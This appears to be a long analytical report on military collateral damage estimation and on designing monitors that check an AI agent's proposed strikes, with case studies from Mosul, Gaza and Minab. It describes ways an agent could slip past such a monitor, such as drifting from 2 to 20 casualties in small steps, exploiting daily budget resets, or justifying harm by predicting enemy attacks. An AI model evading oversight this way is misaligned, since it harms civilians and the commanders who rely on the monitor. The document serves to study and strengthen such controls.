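The casualty cutoff value (NCV) was the number of estimated civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. Level 5 rated a strike "low" if the estimate was at or below the cutoff and "high" if it was above. Decisions on strikes rated "high" went to the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated that authority. The cutoff was not a legal limit, so a strike below it could still be disproportionate and one above it could be lawful.

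Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the cell that operated Predator drones, traced the cutoff to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in an interview with Defense Daily. On October 7, 2001, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar outside his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four people nearby might have been civilians, though Gersten believed they were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. Some months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that commanders would not have to argue with lawyers during an operation. By this account, the cutoff began as a way to let strikes go ahead, although human rights advocates later defended it as a restraint.

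The limit on expected civilian deaths varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. Gersten said the limit would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Gersten later helped run the campaign against Islamic State and sometimes asked for permission to exceed the cutoff. Gersten says that General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". This suggests the higher review added little, at least for the strikes that reached Austin. But that count leaves out strikes that officers redesigned or dropped because they did not want to ask for permission.

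The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. Neither gave figures in the article. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch made a more modest case for the cutoff, saying it forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable.

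Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, saw little use in a cutoff when the military did not check its estimates against actual deaths. This is a serious problem for any numerical limit, because a cutoff of 5 deaths is of little use if nobody knows whether strikes with an estimate of 5 usually kill 2 people or 20. It does not refute Holewinski's argument, because a rough number can still prompt a useful discussion as long as nobody treats it as exact.

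The 2015 version used the cutoff to decide whether Level 5 ended in "low" or "high", so removing it also left the published method without a rule for that decision. The public does not know what replaced the cutoff in the classified version.

French doctrine assigns strike decisions without using a casualty threshold. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, uses the same five levels and is designed to work with the American and NATO methods. It assigns a decision-maker to each level, with more senior people at higher levels. A strike that reaches Level 5 therefore goes to a senior commander whether the estimate is 2 casualties or 20. This rule is harder to manipulate by adjusting a population figure, but it could send many minor cases to senior officers.

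The French defence staff also sets the acceptable risk to civilians for each theatre of operations. CICDE gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. From Level 1 to Level 4, the restrictions on the attack become tighter to keep that risk constant. At Level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and the decision-maker has to accept that the attack will cause collateral damage.

### Estimation software

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but measuring and looking things up takes time, so the military has automated much of the work. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. Defense Daily describes a later algorithm called DCiDE, short for Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation, and its successor, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which incorporated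 it. The Pentagon said the newer tool made the process more streamlined and automated.

An AI monitor could use software of this kind instead of using a language model to estimate how many people a bomb would hurt. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that automated tools depend on accurate locations for no-strike sites, and that some satellite imagery is too coarse to provide them.

Asked how well the tools worked, the Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to isolate one tool's effect on civilian casualties because so many other things influence them. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were both practical and necessary because predicted and actual damage differed. The two answers are partly about different measurements. It is hard to measure how many lives a tool has saved, because nobody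 knows what would have happened without it. But checking the tool's calibration, meaning how closely its estimates match the actual harm over many strikes, requires only the estimates and reliable counts of the harm, though those counts may be difficult to get.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge many of the method's limits. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it doesn't account for unforeseen delivery errors or changes of tactics by the crew. The error circles cover the normal scatter of a working weapon, but not a bomb whose guidance fails.

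It also leaves out people whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Planners must still account for crowds they can foresee, and the 2009 version gives rush-hour traffic, a soccer game and a parade as examples. Whether a crowd is foreseeable depends on what the planners know, so the estimate would leave out the crowd at a weekly market if the analyst had not heard of the market.

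The tables assume soft soil and rolling ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the hazard can reach significantly further on flat, open terrain. They also acknowledge that nobody has properly measured the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although forces have seen it significantly endanger civilians.

The 2015 version adds secondary explosions to the exclusions, because planners cannot consistently predict what will happen when a strike sets off stored weapons or fuel. In 2017, a strike in Mosul caused such an explosion and killed more than 100 civilians. Because of this exclusion, the method might have missed the danger in the *WARBENCH* plan to shoot fuel cans beside a maternity hospital. The method also does not require an estimate for weapons fired directly at a target, such as machine guns and tank cannon, so the snipers' rifles in that plan would probably have been exempt.

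Harm that occurs later or farther from the strike is also easy to miss. The Level 5 formula counts people near the explosion and has no term for a patient whose hospital loses power. CICDE gives the example of a strike on a power plant that supplies a hospital and asks planners to make a particular effort to estimate the consequences, but it provides no formula for doing so.

Finally, the method covers only conventional weapons, not nuclear weapons or non-kinetic means, which act without physical force. An agent that shut down the same power plant through the plant's computers would therefore need a different effect model.

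## How a monitor could turn a forecast into a decision

A collateral damage estimate gives a commander a number to consider. A monitor for an AI agent also needs a rule for acting on each forecast, because the agent will keep proposing actions even if no one has time to study the forecasts.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an AI agent flies an armed drone and proposes to bomb a vehicle workshop at night. A commander approved the target that afternoon. A consequence-based monitor could handle the proposal in six steps:

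1. The agent specifies the action in full, including the coordinates, weapon, fuse setting and time. Nobody can forecast the effects of an order that just says "strike the workshop".
2. The monitor builds its own picture of the scene from recent images, no-strike lists and population data. An agent that has mistaken a clinic for a workshop will describe a workshop, so its description is little use here.
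3. The monitor runs the checks that need no forecast, such as whether the commander's approval is genuine and covers this weapon. If one fails, the strike stops there.
4. An effect model forecasts a range of possible outcomes and the probability of each.
5. The monitor compares this range with limits that people approved in advance.
6. The monitor allows the strike, holds it, refers it to a person or aborts it.

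The monitor would hold the strike if a little more information could settle the matter, for example if a second drone could get a clearer view in five minutes. It would refer the strike to a person if the forecast exceeded a limit that a senior officer could waive, or if the scene was unlike anything the effect model covered. Aborting ends the attack. After release, this may mean steering the bomb into an empty field, if it can still be steered.

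If cloud hides the workshop, the images would show no civilians even if fifty people were inside. The forecast should then cover a wider range of outcomes, which makes it more likely to exceed a limit. Software that recorded "no civilians detected" as "no civilians" would narrow the forecast instead, and the monitor would restrict the agent less in the cases where it has little information.

No public system does all of this for a military AI agent. The closest published design is the "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Lab described in 2009 and 2012. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor is a separate module that vetoes any action breaking a prohibition or leaving an obligation unmet. If the action passes, the governor estimates collateral damage and searches for the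 weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least harm.

The governor was also supposed to ensure that force was proportional. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences this requires. The six steps above avoid the problem by leaving proportionality to the people who approve the strike and set the limits. This makes the monitor easier to build but leaves it unable to check whether those people judged well.

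### Alerts when the scene has changed

A forecast that was sound when an analyst made it may be wrong by the time the bomb falls. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) reported in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that militaries had no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed since the collateral damage estimate. Their employer, the American research organisation CNA, has analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm.

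One proposed alert would compare the images used for the estimate with newer ones taken for the attack, and tell the crew about differences such as extra vehicles beside a building. Another would warn of people or vehicles moving into the target area. Such arrivals were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before an attack and lose sight of the surroundings. A third would detect when a surveillance team had mistakenly switched from following an enemy vehicle to following a civilian one.

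These alerts only require the monitor to detect that the old casualty forecast may no longer apply, which is much easier than making a new one. In the workshop example, three cars that were not there in the afternoon would be enough reason to hold the strike and look again. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that AI might be able to handle this kind of pause, which they call "tactical patience", because it depends on fairly well-defined conditions. They consider AI poorly suited to more open-ended tasks such as devising a different tactic.

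Comparing images can miss people who walk into a building after dark, because they may leave no trace outside it. Lewis and Ilachinski note cases in which forces believed that civilians had left, but families were hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting. Their ideas also remain proposals. They mention Australian field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols, but they saw no militaries seeking to field tools for their value in protecting civilians.

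### Trusted controllers in aircraft

Aviation has gone further, with working systems that overrule the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted at the student over the radio to recover. Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

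*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which an untrusted "primary" controller operates a machine while a simpler, trusted mechanism checks its commands and replaces the dangerous ones. The primary controller can be a person, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller for everyday flying and a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

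One common version, the Simplex filter, is close to a consequence-based monitor in miniature. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out its rule:

actual command = the primary controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the backup controller's command

The filter needs a model of the aircraft but not of the primary controller. This is attractive for AI agents, since nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular action. Developers could also replace the agent without proving the filter safe again.

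A system is in a safe state only if it has broken no safety rule and can still avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the rule against collisions, but it is not in a safe state because braking cannot stop it in time. Similarly, a monitor can prevent an attack with an unguided bomb only until the aircraft drops it. The monitor therefore has to identify the last moment at which each action can be undone and finish its checks before then.

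The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Well-understood equations describe an aircraft's motion, but no such equations predict whether a family will be at home tonight. Choosing a backup action is also much simpler for an aircraft about to hit the ground, because pulling up is almost always right, whereas holding a strike on a rocket launcher may give its crew time to fire.

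Later research eases some of the technical demands. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Most earlier work on self-driving vehicles dealt with immediate dangers such as collisions, but *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the approach to high-level commands. It checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Orders given to a military agent are more like these commands than like control-stick movements.

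### Why the average can mislead

In an aircraft, the filter can often apply a yes-or-no test to the next state. A casualty forecast is a range of possible outcomes, so the monitor needs a way to compare that range with a limit. Comparing only the mean with the limit can hide a small chance of very many casualties, which may be the outcome that matters most.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the workshop is empty and a 10% chance that displaced people are sheltering inside, in which case the strike would kill 40 of them. The mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4 deaths, so the strike passes if the limit is 5. But the strike would kill either no one or 40 people, and one in ten strikes like this would kill eight times as many people as the limit allows.

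A monitor could instead use the 95th percentile, the lowest death toll that the strike has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. To estimate it, software could run the effect model 1,000 times with different assumptions about where the bomb lands and who is inside, rank the predicted death tolls from lowest to highest, and take the 950th. For the workshop, the 95th percentile is 40 deaths, so the strike fails the monitor's test.

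But a percentile ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If a strike near a chemical plant had a 4% chance of killing 400 people and otherwise killed nobody, its 95th percentile would be zero. A monitor could catch both cases with a third measure, the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Forecast | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to kill 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
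| 10% chance of killing 40, otherwise none | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 4% chance of killing 400, otherwise none | 16 | 0 | 320 |

With a limit of 5 on each measure, a monitor using the mean would allow the workshop strike, and one using the percentile would allow the chemical plant strike. A monitor using the mean of the worst 5% would stop both, but that measure depends most on rare events, for which there is the least evidence. A sensible monitor would set separate limits on the mean and on the worst outcomes, and refer any strike that exceeded either limit.

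A commander might set different limits for the mean and worst-case number of deaths, such as 2 and 15 for an important target. To check a forecast against both limits, the monitor needs the full range of possible deaths, which the published US casualty worksheet does not provide.

### Using the most cautious theory that is still plausible

The 10% in the workshop example reflects the monitor's uncertainty about a fixed fact, whether people are sheltering there tonight. Averaging over the possibilities treats this uncertainty like the randomness of a die roll. A more careful monitor could instead predict what would happen if one of the worse possibilities were true.

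In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. They study a guardrail, a program that rejects an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail assigns a starting probability, called a prior, to each of many theories of how the world works, and updates it as evidence arrives to get a posterior. It then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that remains plausible.

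To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A small α keeps unlikely theories on the list, and a large α removes them. The main result is:

probability of harm under the true theory ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

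The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable chance of failure. The guarantee covers every step and every possible action at once, so an agent can't defeat it just by trying many actions.

The proof works because evidence produced by the true theory can make that theory look unlikely for a while, but rarely extremely unlikely. As evidence comes in, one divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list, and the highest prediction on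 the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

An invented example shows how much depends on α. The monitor has three theories about a warehouse, each with a prior probability of one third. After several nights of surveillance, their probabilities are as follows.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that a strike harms civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at night | 80% | 1% |
| Watchmen sometimes sleep there | 15% | 30% |
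| Displaced families live there | 5% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 10%, so a 20% limit would allow the strike. With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory and uses the second theory's 30%, so it rejects the strike. But the guarantee then holds with a probability of just under 70%, because 0.1 is 30% of the one-third prior. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 0.017. The third theory then stays on the list and the guardrail uses its 90%, so it would reject the strike even though the warehouse is probably empty.

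Several conditions make the guarantee hard to apply in war. The guardrail's set of theories has to include the true one, with a prior above zero. If nobody has thought of a clinic in the basement, changing α will not add it to the forecast. The guardrail also has to calculate the posterior probabilities correctly, which is very difficult for realistic theories. Harm has to be a yes-or-no event, so a military version would need a definition such as "more than five civilian casualties". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a simpler result that uses a single cautious theory, but it applies only after an unspecified amount of data. It also requires independent observations from a situation that does not change, which a battlefield does not provide.

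The researchers tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten slot machines, and it learned from each payout which machines paid best. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent risked an explosion by seeking high payouts. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths but the agent earned very little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions. The experiment illustrates the trade-off, but it does not show that the cautious method beats averaging at any setting that leaves the agent useful.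 The first open question that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list is how to limit excessive caution.

Even without its guarantee, the approach could help a monitor. When a cautious theory leads the monitor to reject an action, people can use that theory to work out what to look for. In the warehouse case, the monitor could hold the strike and ask for a night of infrared surveillance to find out whether families live there. That request is more useful to an officer than a message that the risk is 10%.

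### Harm compared with what?

Civilians may come to harm whatever the agent does, so the probability of harm if it acts means little without the probability of harm if it abstains. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that would use an AI predictor to estimate both, and would block the action if the difference was too large. The paper is mainly a theoretical argument that a certain way of training such a predictor would be unlikely to give it dangerous goals of its own.

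They measure the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

added risk = log-odds of harm if the system acts − log-odds of harm if it abstains

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. This makes the guardrail sensitive to actions that create a danger where there was almost none.

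The same feature could cause trouble in a war zone. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of killing civilians. In a quiet district, where the chance of civilian deaths that night is otherwise 0.1%, the strike adds 4.7 to the log-odds of civilian deaths. In a district under heavy shelling, where the chance is already 95%, the same strike adds only 0.1. A guardrail that defined harm as "civilians die in this district tonight" would therefore be most permissive where civilians were already most likely to die. A military monitor should define the event as deaths caused by the action itself, or count the extra casualties.

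Abstaining is also not always safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their method assumes it is, and that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis. If the rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, not striking may cost more civilian lives than striking. It would be safer for the monitor to report the harm from the strike in full and refer the case to someone who can weigh it against the threat. If the monitor instead subtracted the lives the strike would save, an agent could justify almost any harm by predicting a worse attack by the enemy, and such predictions are much harder to check than a bomb's blast radius.

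When a commander has already approved a strike, the approved plan is another useful baseline. Suppose the plan was a small bomb at 2 a.m., with a forecast of 2 casualties, and the agent now proposes a larger bomb at 6 a.m., with a forecast of 9. Both plans cause harm compared with doing nothing, but comparing them with each other shows that the agent's changes are forecast to add 7 casualties that nobody approved.

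This comparison fails if the plan itself was bad. If the commander did not know that families lived next door, an agent that follows the plan exactly causes no more harm than the plan did, however many people it kills. The monitor therefore needs both baselines. It compares the agent's action with the approved plan to detect when the agent departs from it, and with abstention to measure the total harm. The plan used as a baseline also has to stay fixed, because if every accepted change became the new plan, the agent could go from 2 casualties to 20 in steps of 2 without any single step looking large.

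### Limits on the total

An agent that stays within its limit on every action can still do great harm over a campaign. In the slot-machine game, one guardrail used the true theory, so its forecasts were perfect, and it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. The agent still died often. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving 25 of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

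The 2026 paper has one threshold for each decision and another for everything the system does. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable decisions could combine into a larger harm, so meeting the first threshold does not guarantee meeting the second. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions but leave the details to future work.

A monitor can add up the forecasts for each strike in a campaign, but the risk of a very high death toll also depends on whether the forecast errors are linked. If a campaign has 20 strikes like the one on the workshop, each with a 10% chance of killing 40 people, the mean total is 80 deaths. If the risks are independent, the 95th percentile is 160 deaths, which is four bad strikes. But all 20 forecasts might rely on the same outdated population table, so every strike could go badly for the same reason. If the strikes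 either all go badly or all go well, the 95th percentile is 800 deaths. A monitor that wrongly assumed independence would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of the campaign.

Adding up the forecasts for separate actions can miss harm that the actions cause together. If three power lines supply a hospital, cutting any one may do no harm, so a correct forecast for each cut alone would be zero harm. Cutting all three shuts down the hospital. The monitor therefore has to forecast each new action together with what the agent has already done and what other agents are doing nearby.

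A budget also needs to cover a sensible period and group of agents. If it resets at midnight, an agent could use one day's allowance at 11.59 p.m. and the next day's two minutes later. If ten agents have separate budgets, together they could cause ten times the harm that anyone intended. A limit on total harm can also encourage harm if people treat the unused part as permission. The monitor should send the next action to a person once the limit is reached, but having plenty left should not excuse a strike that planners could have carried out with less harm.

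### The objection that numbers displace judgement

These calculations may look like what the law of war is meant to avoid. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, traces the military's reliance on numbers from the Vietnam War to today's AI systems. Dorsey argues that relying too much on computer models could displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

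This can happen through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. A commander who sees a forecast of 3 casualties may keep an estimate near 3 even after learning that a school has reopened next door. The old casualty cutoff could similarly make any number below it feel acceptable. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues that an algorithm that flags a target "does more than inform human decision-making; it shapes it".

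Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the problem of automation bias, in which people defer to a computer's output even when it is wrong. It cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person the Lavender system had marked as a target. It also argues that a force cannot choose a faster method of attack and then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. By the same reasoning, if an agent proposes strikes faster than officers can review the ones the monitor refers to them, the force has to slow the agent down.

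A monitor should use its forecast to stop a strike or send it to a senior officer, but never to authorise one. A forecast of 30 deaths could trigger either response. Even if the forecast is zero, the strike can go ahead only if someone has already decided that the target is lawful and that the expected harm is not excessive. The monitor then adds a chance to catch a mistake without taking any decision away from the commander. An officer who distrusts the forecast can still reject a strike that the monitor would allow.

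This reply works only if someone has actually made that decision. Suppose an agent finds its own targets and attacks them unless the monitor objects. A one-way rule would be a formality in such a system, because the monitor's failure to object would in effect approve each attack, even though the monitor officially authorises nothing.

Even with a person in charge, officers may check less carefully if they believe the monitor will catch their mistakes. An armed force could test this in exercises by planting unlawful or excessive strikes among ordinary ones and comparing how many of the planted strikes officers reject with and without the monitor. It could also reduce anchoring by having officers record their own view before they see the forecast, and by showing them the range of predicted outcomes and the reason for a referral instead of a single number. If officers still caught fewer bad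 strikes with the monitor, and the monitor did not make up the difference, the objection would hold in practice even if the rules kept a person in charge.

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules and safeguards in place. A monitor that can only stop or refer strikes would not meet that demand, because the agent would still choose what to attack.

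## How far casualty forecasts in war have missed

Nobody outside the Pentagon, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say how accurate its casualty estimates are. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article that Larry Lewis co-wrote, stated that the collateral damage estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". The Joint Staff study that Lewis worked on in 2010 had already asked the military to compare its estimates with real data.

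The military still had not done so by January 2021, when Lewis told Defense Daily that this was because no office was responsible for such work and no money was set aside for it. No later public account describes such a study, though a classified one could exist. The Pentagon's civilian harm teams would be the most likely to carry one out, but they have shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

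Suppose the military gathered 200 strikes that each had a casualty estimate of 2. If the estimates were calibrated, investigators would find a total of about 400 casualties. If they found 900, analysts would know that strikes with an estimate of 2 had caused 4.5 casualties on average. Lewis points out that the method may also overestimate harm in some situations, in which case commanders are giving up strikes for no reason. Overestimates are harder to detect, because nobody learns what a cancelled strike would have done.

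Correcting the average would not be enough, because the worst misses are rare and very large. If 1,000 strikes each had an estimate of zero casualties, and 999 hurt nobody while one killed 105 people, the forecast would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every death. Raising each estimate from 0 to 0.1 would fix the average without changing any decisions. A useful study would need to find what set the one bad strike apart. One place to look is strikes on buildings, which Lewis told Defense Daily systematically cause casualties that nobody anticipated when approving the strike.

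### The people inside the building in Mosul

The best-documented case of this kind is the American strike of March 17, 2017, in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of west Mosul. Two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building were threatening Iraqi counterterrorism troops within 65 metres of it. An aircraft dropped one GBU-38, a 558-pound satellite-guided bomb, with a delayed fuse. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. A US investigation found that the strike killed 105 civilians.

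Defense Daily reconstructed the decision from documents that CENTCOM released under the Freedom of Information Act. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the attack, said that planners had not made even an informal collateral damage estimate just before the strike. His reasons were that the snipers were an immediate threat and that surveillance of civilian movements had indicated that few civilians were likely to be in the building. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson did not know about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had.

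Even if a formal estimate had been made, it might well have been low too. As an invented example, suppose the building had 4,000 square feet of floor space and the population table gave 5 people per 1,000 square feet. Even if the bomb affected everyone inside, the formula would give 4 × 5 = 20 casualties. An estimate of 100 would require a density of 25 people per 1,000 square feet, which no planner would assume for an ordinary house. The surveillance would probably have lowered the estimate further, since analysts are supposed to prefer a specific count to the table. The published method also leaves out secondary explosions.

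Two days without video should have widened the range of the casualty forecast, so a monitor should record when somebody last had a proper view of the building, as well as what they saw.

A low expectation of harm can also influence the choice of weapon. The strike director said the options included a 285-pound bomb and low-collateral versions of the larger bombs, but that the targeting cell typically reserved the low-collateral versions for protected buildings such as schools, mosques and hospitals. Nobody can say whether one of them would have left the planted explosives intact.

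Some critics think the US had reason to expect civilians in the building. John Emery, who has written on the ethics of algorithmic targeting, told Defense Daily that the US had "assumed away" a high probability of civilian casualties that its own earlier assessment had identified. The released documents conflict on whether CENTCOM had received such a warning. If it had, the people planning the strike failed to act on a correct forecast, and inadequate surveillance was not the main problem.

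### Estimating a household from its neighbourhood in Gaza

Forces that strike homes in large numbers have little time to watch each one, so they rely on population models instead. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza had often assessed the risk to civilians with a crude statistical model, based mainly on estimates of mobile phone use across a wider neighbourhood. In earlier campaigns, officers had more often watched the particular building.

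+972 Magazine had described a similar shortcut that April. According to its intelligence sources, software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents believed to have left. If half were believed to have left, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

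This calculation can give the correct total for a neighbourhood even when its estimate for every house is wrong. Suppose ten houses each held 10 people, half of the 100 residents fled, and the 50 who stayed gathered in the two houses with the strongest walls, 25 in each. The model puts 5 people in every house, so its total of 50 is correct, but its estimate is 5 too high for each of the eight empty houses and 20 too low for each of the other two.

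The choice of targets makes this worse. An officer who wants to kill a fighter at home will strike an occupied house, so the eight empty houses shouldn't count and the right estimate is 25. The *Times* reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, so an estimate of 5 would be within the limit and one of 25 would exceed it.

The Israeli army disputes that its estimates were careless. In April 2024, responding to the reporting on its AI tools, it said its procedures require an individual assessment of expected collateral damage for each target, using a variety of methods and intelligence. It told the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7 but that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. Neither reply shows how accurate the estimates were. To show that, the army would have to compare them with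 the number of people its strikes killed.

### The school in Minab that was listed as a military site

A perfect population model would not have prevented the children's deaths at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The UN's fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

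US databases listed the compound as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it had once been. But by 2017 the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base next door. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

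These details come from Torpey, who relays what officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg. The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. The same officials said its inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. In March, President Trump had said he thought Iran was responsible. In May, Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

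The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission also found that US forces had relied on insufficiently checked intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. This is consistent with the outdated record, since a report of a commander is easier to believe when the database lists the building as a Guard Corps facility.

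The mission received no reply from Washington, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes its legal reasoning, while still calling the war itself an act of aggression and expressing no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during it. The legal dispute matters for assigning guilt, but judging forecasts only requires knowing that the building was a school and that the database listed it as something else.

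People had mistaken the school for a base years before the strike. AI apparently had no part in that mistake, but it did have a part in the strike. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time for extra checks. CENTCOM's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the department's civilian harm teams reviewed the site.

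Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if both statements are true, the software could have contributed if its users checked the records less because they trusted it.

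No official has published a casualty estimate for the strike. The method leaves out people inside a purely military target, so analysts who trusted the database might have estimated harm to the surrounding area very accurately but counted nobody in the school.

### Adding the chance of hitting the wrong target

The Minab error points to a flaw in how people read casualty estimates. An estimate of 1 normally means "1 casualty if this is the target we think it is". A commander needs to know how many casualties to expect from the strike, including the possibility that it is not:

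expected casualties = (chance the target is right × casualties if right) + (chance it is wrong × casualties if wrong)

Suppose analysts are 95% sure of the target and expect 1 civilian casualty if they are right. If they are wrong, the building is full of civilians and the strike will cause 12 casualties. The expected number of civilian casualties is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.55. The ordinary estimate of 1, which assumes they are right, is more than a third too low.

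A strike on a wrongly identified target usually kills many more civilians than a strike on a correct one, because planners choose the weapon, angle and hour to protect the people around the target. If the target is actually a home or a school, those choices center the explosion on civilians.

The result depends heavily on how often identification fails. The figures below keep the same 1 and 12 casualties.

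| Chance the target is right | Estimate that assumes it is right | True expectation | Share of expected harm due to wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 95% | 1 | 1.55 | 39% |
| 90% | 1 | 2.10 | 57% |
| 80% | 1 | 3.20 | 75% |

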